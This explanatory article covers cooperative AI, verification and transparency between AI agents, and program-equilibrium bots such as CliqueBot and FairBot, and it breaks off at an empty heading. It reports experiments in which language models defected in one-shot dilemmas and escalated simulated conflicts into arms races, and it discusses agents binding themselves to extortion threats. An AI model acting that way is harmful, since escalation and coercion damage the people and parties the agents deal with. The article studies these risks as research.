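# Verification and Transparency Between AI Agents: Why They Were Favoured as Aids to Cooperation, and When They Help Exploitation

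## Why self-interested agents fail to cooperate

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone, such as booking freight or haggling over a price, with little supervision. When two agents deal with each other, each must judge whether the other has told the truth and will keep its word. Transparency helps by letting an agent look into the other, and verification helps by letting it check particular claims about the other. The same problem arises between the companies that build agents and between states. It belongs to the field of cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) described as AI research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. Some researchers in the field want to speed up work on verification because they expect it to help cooperation more than coercion.

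How verification could help depends on why agents so often fail to cooperate when all of them would gain from it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain this failure without assuming that the agents are malicious or stupid.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice first. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

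| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs can be read to mean that a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested a game of this kind on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested accomplices who can each confess or stay silent.

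If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Row therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so two self-interested players both defect and both get 0. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defecting and get 3 instead of 2.

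Yet both players prefer 2, 2 to 0, 0. Moving from 0, 0 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from 0, 0 to 3, −1 is not, because the cooperator loses. The dilemma is that both players can see a Pareto improvement but neither can reach it by acting alone.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a version of this problem in which both agents mean well. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both clean streets, each ends up with 30,000 units. If both pay for climate work, each ends up with 40,000. But whatever the other does, a fund gains 10,000 units by moving its money from climate work to its own streets, so both funds spend their money on streets.

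AI agents also fail to cooperate in these dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four of them. In single-round play, both large and small models defected throughout, including those that reason at length before answering.

The usual remedy is repetition, since players who expect to meet again can punish a defection next time. Conitzer and Oesterheld object that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. In *CoopEval*, the cooperation that repetition had produced fell sharply when the models kept meeting new partners. Cooperation is therefore harder to achieve in one-shot games.

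### Two causes of costly failure

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked a more general question about states. Fighting brings losses to both sides, so why don't rational parties agree on roughly what the fight would have given them and avoid those losses?

Fearon's example has two parties dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let A win with probability *p*, and let the costs of fighting be *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither side is risk-seeking, any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both than fighting. This range exists because fighting is costly, even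 when one side is much more likely to win.

Something must stop the parties from finding a bargain in that range, or from keeping to it. Fearon thinks only two explanations really work. (Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, but regards this as a weak candidate, since side payments or a lottery can usually divide them.)

One explanation is that each party has private information, meaning facts the other doesn't know, and a reason to misrepresent it. If both parties in the example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them both. Sharing what they know would bring their estimates closer together and let them find a split they both prefer to fighting. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, because looking strong gets it a better deal. The same thing happens in everyday lawsuits. When a builder and a customer dispute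 a bill, each knows things about the strength of their own case that the other doesn't, and each has reason to sound confident. They may end up paying for a trial whose likely result they could have agreed on in advance.

Sometimes a party wants to prove its strength but can't do so without weakening its position. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, Russian leaders had almost no doubt that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Persuading the Russians of this might have won Japan concessions. But the Russians would not have believed a mere claim, and, as Fearon points out, explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

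The other explanation is that the parties cannot commit. They can see a bargain that both prefer, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, a promise to leave each other alone gives little assurance. Repeated interaction does not help either, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the everyday case of a car buyer who has paid while the seller still holds the title. Both wanted the sale, but the seller would now do better by keeping the car and the money. Most buyers never notice the problem because, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, credit cards and consumer protection law solve much of it.

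The mistrust in these cases comes from the situation, which gives one party a reason to break the deal even if nobody is hiding anything. So information can settle a quarrel that rests on mistaken estimates of strength, but it doesn't help the gunslingers, who already understand each other perfectly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise treat information gaps and commitment problems as separate sources of risk among AI agents.

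### Why talk fails and a conditional commitment works

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a pure commitment problem. Both players know all the payoffs, so neither has anything to explain to the other. Suppose Row announces that it will cooperate. Column does best to defect whether or not it believes Row, since defecting earns it 3 if Row cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if Row defects. Row wants Column to cooperate whatever Row itself plans to do, so it would make the same announcement either way, and Column learns nothing from it.

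Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Fearon shows that such messages can be uninformative when states bargain. If a state softened its demands whenever its opponent claimed to be ready to fight, every opponent would make that claim, and the state would learn nothing from it.

Talk helps players whose interests mostly agree, and it can steady play over many rounds. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired small language models for ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The share of rounds in which both cooperated was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game. But without messages,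 two of the four models switched actions in nearly every round, which a player who understood the incentives would be unlikely to do. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a capable agent would act with a single chance to cheat.

A conditional commitment solves the dilemma. It is a binding policy whose action depends on what the other party does or has committed to do. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if Column cooperates, and to defect otherwise. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates, and Row also gets 2. If Row had committed to cooperate unconditionally, Column would have defected, taking 3 and leaving Row with −1. The two charitable funds could also make conditional commitments, each pledging its money to climate work if the other does too. Some US states are attempting this on a larger scale through the National Popular Vote Interstate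 Compact, which Dafoe and colleagues cite. Each member commits to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote if enough other states make the same commitment.

All of this assumes that Column can check whether Row's commitment is real. Suppose Column thinks it is real with probability *q*, and expects Row to defect if it isn't. Cooperating then brings Column 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 on average, and defecting brings 0, so Column should cooperate only if *q* is above one third. Row can't raise *q* just by claiming to be committed, because an uncommitted Row gains even more from being believed (3 instead of 2). The threshold also rises with the loss from misplaced cooperation. If Column lost 18 instead of 1, *q* would have to exceed nine tenths. Row also needs a reliable report of Column's choice in order to match it.

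The experiments in *CoopEval* fit this account. Of the remedies that Tewolde and colleagues compared, contracts and mediators worked best. Under contracts, players make payments that depend on what each does, while mediators act for any player that delegates to them. In both cases, the players know the terms beforehand, and carrying them out doesn't depend on the players' goodwill. The rules of the experiment guaranteed that the terms would be carried out, but agents outside the experiment would need another source for that guarantee.

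### Transparency, verification, commitment and trust

Transparency, verification, commitment and trust are different things, though people often use the words almost interchangeably. Transparency is the degree to which one agent can observe another's code, reasoning, private information or behaviour. Verification is establishing that a claim about an agent is true without trusting the agent that makes it. A commitment restricts what an agent will do later by making other actions worse for that agent or impossible. Trust is a willingness to rely on another agent that one has not checked or cannot check.

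Code can be visible without anyone understanding it. Lorè and colleagues worked with models whose weights anyone can download, and they could intervene directly on the models' calculations. In two of the models, they found a component whose removal made play less steady. That is far from enough for a counterpart to predict what either model will do in the next negotiation. Although such a model is highly transparent, the claim that it will keep a deal remains unverified.

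A fact can also be verified without revealing the information behind it. A house buyer's bank can confirm that the buyer has enough money to meet the asking price without disclosing the balance. If the seller trusts the bank, this verifies the one fact the sale depends on without showing how much more the buyer could pay. Dafoe and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements, often cryptographic, in which the owner of some information lets others use it for one narrow purpose and otherwise keeps it private.

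Suppose a developer has locked in the rule "cooperate if and only if the other side does", but the agent meets its counterpart only through a chat window. The counterpart can't see that the agent's promise is binding. To the counterpart, the agent looks the same as a liar sending the same messages, so the commitment leaves *q* unchanged and gains the agent nothing.

Agents may also fail to act on their stated or visible intentions. Philosophers have imagined players whose intentions others can read completely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises the worry that even these players may not carry out an intention once they would benefit from ignoring it. Others then have to rely on trust. The car buyer who pays first has to trust the seller, who already has the money and doesn't need to trust the buyer.

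More transparency may therefore provide nothing that cooperation was missing. If the obstacle is private information, the parties need to verify a fact, and if they have trouble committing, they need a commitment that they can verify is binding. Neither remedy requires one agent to have full access to another's internal workings, and an agent can have good reason to refuse such access, as the Japanese general staff did.

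### Why software may be easier to check

Software agents are easier to inspect and test repeatedly than people are. Nobody can inspect a negotiator's brain for a plan to cheat, or send the same negotiator into the same meeting a thousand times with no memory of the earlier ones. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, so a tester can put a copy of an agent into a trial situation, watch what it does, and run the trial again. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that programs may be able to read one another's code before acting. They also suggest a form of disarmament for software, in which two sides take turns adding code that rules out some of their own options, each confirming the other's last step before taking the next. Unlike an intention, which a person may abandon when the time comes to act, a strategy written into a program stays fixed as long as the program is unchanged,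 and it determines what kind of player the agent is.

The same malleability also makes cooperation harder. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats promises between AI agents as cheap talk because someone can start and terminate an agent at will, so it may lack the stable reputation that sustains long-term dealings among people. The paper explores a remedy in which all the agents can observe and sign a contract. Testing a copy of an agent also has limits. The copy's good behaviour in a trial is evidence about the other party's agent only if that agent runs the same program, and its owner can swap the program between the trial and the deal.

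## The argument for promoting verification first

Parts of the argument that verification will help cooperation more than coercion appear in several works on cooperative AI from 2020 to 2022, but no single paper sets out the whole argument.

### Where the argument came from

In 2020 Jesse Clifton wrote a research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton thought that advanced AI systems might be fairly transparent to one another and able to build elaborate commitment devices, and wanted to know how this would affect the risk of conflict. The agenda included open-source game theory, the study of players who can read each other's source code. Andrew Critch and David Krueger also made it a research subject that year, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). Clifton did not assume that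 AI would make agents more credible. People have evolved signals that are hard to fake, such as visible anger, which machines lack.

Dafoe and colleagues asked whether researchers can identify capabilities that are disproportionately useful for mutually beneficial cooperation, as opposed to coercion (getting something through threats or force). They suggested that cheap talk might be one. They also listed tools that may help honest agents reveal information without helping dishonest ones, including trusted mediators, reputation systems and trusted hardware that can verify observations. For example, a self-driving car with tamper-proof sensor recordings could provide evidence about who caused a crash. For commitment, they suggested multilateral devices, such as legal contracts, which bind nobody until several parties consent.

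They offered all this as a hypothesis. They called cheap talk "plausibly" biased towards cooperation and gave a short reason. They phrased their suggestion about multilateral commitment as a question beginning with "perhaps" and gave no argument for it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million philanthropic commitment, follows a funding principle it calls differential progress. It wants research to advance capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments more than dual-use capabilities, which can also be used for deception and manipulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the general idea in 2002, when he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

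Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for the principle in the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. They said that even skills central to cooperation can reduce social welfare, because an agent that understands others well can also manipulate them. They added that nobody can know whether they are making differential progress without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and described their own work on this as early-stage.

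Verification is one candidate for differential progress. The case for promoting it rests on four premises:

1. Costly failures of cooperation come largely from private information and from the inability to commit.
2. Verification eases both problems.
3. Verification helps promises and true statements more than it helps threats and lies.
4. Deliberate support changes which tools people build, and when.

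If the first two claims are true, verification is useful. But many things are useful to both cooperators and extortionists, so the case for favouring verification also needs the claim about threats and lies. Even then, a funder has no reason to act if companies would build the same tools anyway.

### Failures that verification would not prevent

The first premise rests on Fearon's explanation of war, which Dafoe and colleagues apply to failures of cooperation between rational agents in general.

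Much of the argument depends on the agents being rational. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models escalated conflicts, even when peaceful options were available, and arms races developed from neutral starting conditions. Better information or firmer promises might not have prevented this. Clifton also doubted whether AI systems would bargain rationally, since people may dictate how they bargain and training may give them human-like bargaining habits.

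Rational agents can also fail to agree because there are too many acceptable deals. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one is certain to insist on $60, the other does best to accept $40. But if both have already bound themselves to insist on $60, they get nothing, even if each can check the other's commitment perfectly. Verification prevents this only if one agent sees the other's commitment before making its own, and then whoever committed first gets the larger share. Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race", in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do.

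Verification addresses many important failures, but not all. It helps most with careful bargainers held back by doubt, and less with agents that escalate out of habit or demand too much.

### What verification can supply

The used-car market, an example Hammond and colleagues take from the economist George Akerlof, shows how verification eases an information problem. Suppose a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a bad car is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Half the cars are good, and buyers can't tell which. A car is worth $7,000 to a buyer on average, so buyers won't offer more than that, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left and offer at most $4,000. No good cars are sold, although each sale would have left the buyer and seller $2,000 better off in total. An inspection that both sides trust makes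 the sale possible if it costs less than $2,000.

Commitment is harder, because verification can only reveal a commitment that already exists. Even then, it may not cover the whole system that has to carry out the commitment. Clifton imagines two robots playing the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program and see that its output is "cooperate", but this doesn't prove that the robot will press the matching button. Similarly, if an AI agent makes payments, its counterpart could inspect its program without verifying the system that sends the money.

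In 2025, Hammond and colleagues accepted that agents able to read each other's code could, in theory, build trust and reach better outcomes, but they found that this kind of mutual transparency had "yet to find practical applications". They also pointed to proofs that testing copies of an agent can reduce losses from mistrust, but said researchers had yet to study this with real-world strategic agents. They called practical tools for trust and transparency an important open problem.

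Researchers have since begun to test commitments on language models, but in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues the rules guaranteed that every contract would be kept. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde presents that work as the start of a longer programme to find out which mechanisms work in practice, and why.

### Lies, promises and threats

The claim that verification helps promises more than threats matters most to the argument and has the least direct support. The closest support is Dafoe and colleagues' reason for favouring cheap talk, which is that an agent can ignore the channel if listening doesn't benefit it. If a seller's messages mislead a buyer more often than they help, the buyer can stop reading them and is then no worse off than if the channel had never existed. Channels that stay in use should therefore benefit listeners. This works only if listeners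 eventually notice that they are losing, because a buyer who never discovers the deception will keep reading.

The analogy holds for some kinds of verification, such as an inspector's report, which a buyer can ignore as easily as a sales pitch. A verified commitment is different because it changes what the party making it will do, as well as what the listener believes. Suppose an agent proves that it has bound itself to publish a rival's secrets unless the rival pays. The rival can ignore the proof, but the agent will still publish the secrets. A reputation for never paying might have deterred the threat, but only if the rival had it before the agent made the commitment.

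An agent can protect itself from inspection by refusing it, but only if disclosure is voluntary and refusing does the agent little harm. Refusing can harm the agent because others may infer that it has something to hide.

Dafoe and colleagues give the opposing case in the same paper. They warn that knowing a target's weaknesses is an important advantage in coercion, and note that Machiavelli and Sun Tzu both advised studying an adversary's capabilities and intentions. They say that commitment is often essential for threats as well as promises. The ability to send messages that others believe are honest is just as useful for deception.

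Verification seems to help true statements more than lies, and it does better in this respect than most cooperative skills. Persuasiveness makes people more likely to believe whatever the speaker says, while a reliable check makes them more likely to believe only what is true. A trusted inspection won't help the owner of a bad car sell it, though charm might. This advantage depends on the check covering what matters, since a seller could pay for an inspection of the engine and say nothing about the brakes.

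But a threat can be true. If an agent has bound itself to do harm unless someone pays, a verification tool can confirm its threat. Some harmful schemes also rely on promises. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore them.

Whether verification favours promises over threats therefore depends on which commitments the tools support. A good reason to prefer multilateral commitments is that an agent can decline to sign a contract it would lose from, much as a listener can ignore cheap talk, while the target of a one-sided commitment has no such choice. This protection is incomplete, since an agent may sign only because someone has threatened it, and the signatories may agree to something that harms outsiders. The two kinds of commitment are also hard to separate because, as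 Dafoe and colleagues observe, a set of one-sided conditional commitments can achieve the same result as a multilateral one. A tool flexible enough to support this could also bind an agent to a threat that nobody else agreed to.

Reputation systems may also favour cooperation over coercion, though less strongly. Hammond and colleagues accept that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats even when doing so harms its own interests. But they think this strategy is often less viable because the agent would have to absorb that harm and avoid punishment afterwards. An agent with a reputation for keeping its promises would not face such punishment.

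How strong the bias needs to be depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. Suppose a verification tool adds *g* to the parties' joint welfare in an honest encounter and subtracts *l* when one of them uses it for extortion. If a share *t* of encounters are extortion, the tool does good on average when (1 − *t*)*g* is greater than *tl*, or when *t* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With the $2,000 gain from the car sale and an $18,000 loss from extortion, the tool does more harm than good if more than a tenth of encounters are extortion. The tool may also raise *t*, because extortion is more profitable when victims can verify the threat.

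This makes differential progress hard to measure. A researcher who tested the tool only on car sales would find it only beneficial, but including enough cases of extortion could reverse that result. Under the foundation's definition, a capability should raise welfare in a wide range of environments, but someone still has to choose the environments and how much weight to give each.

Dafoe and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't require researchers to separate good capabilities from bad ones. They propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance, even if coercive skill grows as a by-product. They suggest that gains in cooperative skill should add up, while gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard keep roughly the same chances against each other. They also appeal to history, in which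 larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

But coercive gains cancel out only if both sides make them. If one company's agents can inspect everyone else's while hiding their own code, that company gains an advantage. Dafoe and colleagues also say that the argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. For destructive capabilities, they rely on deterrence and observe that destruction has not increased since nuclear weapons arrived. That record offers limited reassurance, because a single failure of deterrence could outweigh decades of success.

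They also point out that cooperation often depends on coercion, which complicates any attempt to promote only harmless tools. People can rely on a contract partly because a court will punish whoever breaks it, and a commitment device that could never impose a penalty would lose much of its value for honest agents too.

### Whether funding changes what people build

Even if verification favours cooperation, funding it achieves little when companies would develop the same tools just as soon without help. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. According to its guidelines, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the foundation was unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, since such work can usually attract other money.

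Some verification work may fail this test. Companies want customers and trading partners to trust their agents, and Hammond and colleagues expect incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments. A grant for a basic commitment device might therefore only pay for something a payments company was about to build. Companies have weaker reasons to pay for features that mainly protect other people, such as limits on the threats an agent can make, so the case for outside support is stronger for those features.

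Timing is another reason to promote verification first. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for a 2026 funding call by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, warns that new protocols for agent interaction tend to put usefulness ahead of security. Each protocol becomes more valuable as more agents adopt it, so an early design may be hard to replace. The agenda also suggests that outsiders may already have limited influence, since it calls replacing established protocols a less tractable direction and asks researchers to test and strengthen the existing ones.

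The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (June 2026) announced up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when agents with different owners interact. (ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.) The selection criteria, in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, include whether a market or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem.

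Schmidt Sciences requests methods that let agents prove their properties, resources and authority to act. For strategically sensitive information, it suggests zero-knowledge techniques, which prove a claim without revealing anything else. It also wants ways for agents to commit credibly without an outside enforcer, for example by delegating a task to a sub-agent whose code others can check. It is especially interested in mutually conditional commitments and verifiable ways to revoke authority, and it asks for defences against threats and malicious delegates. It will not fund work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, even at cooperation in general, unless the work has a clear safety motivation.

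These requests are close to what the argument recommends, since the funders favour commitments shared by several parties and treat threats as a problem to design against. But the funders have not treated the argument as settled. In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do in situations that call for cooperation. "Information Asymmetries and Transparency" was a separate grant area, and Caltech's listing of the foundation's interests does not label it high-priority. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes one of the priority areas, invites research on how far beneficial cooperative capabilities can be developed ahead of harmful ones. Applicants could study whether a given capability does more good than harm overall, or only in particular settings.

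## Agents that read each other's source code

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at once, so neither can make its choice depend on the other's. They can do so if they hand their decisions to computer programs that read each other's source code before acting. Game theorists have studied this case since the 1980s. In theory, this extreme form of transparency can let self-interested agents make conditional commitments that they otherwise couldn't.

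### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs the player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could ignore its input and always defect. It could also cooperate whenever the other program contains the word "please", but an opponent could exploit this by adding the word to a program that defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a program game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own program.

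According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2013), credit Howard with introducing the concept of program equilibrium. Tennenholtz defined it formally and developed a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), starting from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each would rather both share than neither, but would most like to use the other's disk and keep their own closed.

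### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

Suppose Row and Column both submit CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits any other program, the texts differ and Column's program defects. Row then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, and can't get the 3 that comes from defecting against a cooperator. Row therefore does better to keep CliqueBot, and the same holds for Column. The players cooperate even though they play only once and can't punish defection later.

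CliqueBot also avoids a problem with many conditional promises, which can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's action, the promises are consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they don't determine which occurs. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the action it produces. CliqueBot does this by comparing the programs' texts, which are fixed before either program runs, so the comparison always gives a definite answer.

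People can use the same device without software. In another of their examples, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer whom everyone knows to be either flexible or tough. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse then has a reason to hire a flexible lawyer.

Reading code makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If Column submits a program that always defects, Row can't get more than 0, so two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

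CliqueBot is also brittle, because it rejects partners over differences that don't matter. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them, even though comments don't affect what a program does. They will also defect if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that even their two well-meaning charitable funds would pass the test, since each fund's AI might contain code specific to its own causes. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to judge every partner in advance.

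### Fair and unfair bargains

Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, program equilibria can produce every set of payoffs that is both feasible and individually rational, and no others. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, produces it. It is individually rational if every player gets at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when it responds as well as it can. Game theorists call results like Tennenholtz's folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games.

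The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's agreed strategy and the punishment for each player who deviates. If all the texts match, every program plays its agreed strategy. If one player submits a different text, the other programs hold that player to its threat point. A player who deviates alone therefore gets no more than it would have under the agreement.

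In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 0, because the other can always defect. Programs can therefore support any feasible agreement that gives both players at least 0, including very unequal ones. Suppose the agreed text makes Column always cooperate and Row cooperate with a probability of 40%. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3, so on average Row gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and Column gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Column can't gain by submitting a different program, because Row's program would then defect and leave Column with at most 0. Both this agreement and the one that gives each player 2 are equilibria.

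Kalai and colleagues proved a more complete folk theorem for games between two players. Their commitment devices are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the game as it stands. The devices also allow bargains that Tennenholtz's programs can't reach, because those programs randomise independently of each other. One of their games shows the difference:

| | Column fights | Column gives way |
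|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A fair coin toss to decide who gives way would give each player 5 on average. If the players randomise separately, and each gives way with probability *p*, each expects 2(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p* − 8*p*². This peaks at only 3.125, when *p* = 3/8, because the players sometimes both fight or both give way. Kalai and colleagues instead let the players run a lottery together. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If either player picks its number at random, the result is random too, so the other cannot rig it. Each player can secure 2 by fighting. The efficient bargains that the devices support range from 2 for Row and 8 for Column to the reverse, with 5 each in the middle.

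These theorems support the claim that transparency can solve commitment problems, but they give no reason to expect fair solutions, because programs that read each other can enforce an unequal bargain as reliably as an equal one.

The players must also settle on the same bargain. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect cheap talk to help the parties choose. Talk alone can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it becomes useful once the players have binding commitments to choose between. Kalai and colleagues also suggest offering only commitment devices that lead to efficient or fair outcomes. The designer of a protocol for AI agents could try this, but would have to decide what counts as fair and prevent agents from using others.

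### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that decides whether to cooperate based on what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A proof here is a series of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. Statements about what a program will output can be translated into statements about whole numbers, so many of them can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

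Barasz and colleagues mostly ignored limits on computing time. In a 2019 journal article, Critch analysed a version that a real computer could in principle run. This program searches every possible proof of up to *k* characters and defects unless one shows that the other program cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

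Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so it never gets −1.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the search limit *k* is large enough. This is hard to foresee, because Row's FairBot cooperates only if it proves that Column's will, and Column's cooperates only if it proves that Row's will. Each proof seems to depend on the other, so one might expect both to search until they reach the limit and then defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, around 95% predicted defection.

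The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P. So a system that could prove this about 0 = 1 could also prove that 0 = 1. The theorem is surprising because "if P has a proof, then P is true" sounds like something a reliable system should be able to prove about every statement.

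To apply the theorem, let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for the FairBots to find. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true.
2. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too. The system therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
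3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof of P and cooperates.

Löb's theorem seems to produce the proof from nothing. The missing piece is a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to build without creating a paradox. Call it S, and let it mean "if S has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "S has a proof". Combining this with S gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and since they act on such a proof, they do cooperate. This reasoning has shown that if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what S means, so the reasoning is itself a proof of S. S therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate. The argument never needs an endless chain in which each program proves what the other has proved. (Critch's contribution was to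 show that a version of it still works when the programs can consider only proofs of limited length.)

FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate but not to defect. A proof that two FairBots cooperate would therefore make them both cooperate, while a proof that they defect would have no such effect. This distinguishes mutual cooperation from mutual defection, which might otherwise seem just as consistent, since two FairBots that found no proof would both defect.

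Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so a player facing it can't get 3, and the most that player can get is the 2 it already has.

FairBot is much less brittle than CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and sometimes even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Critch extended the result to a broad class of programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other program will. Any two programs in this class cooperate if their search limits are large enough.

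FairBot cooperates only with programs that it can analyse. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives designers a reason to write clear code. But FairBot will also defect against an honest program that is too complicated to prove anything about. The search for a proof can also be slow, because the time needed to try every possible proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try promising proofs first. If both began with the proof that they will cooperate, they would finish almost at once.

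Barasz and colleagues also objected that FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator and leaves it with −1. Reading code lets guarded agents trust each other, but it also lets them identify and exploit an agent that trusts everyone.

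### When more analysis leads to defection

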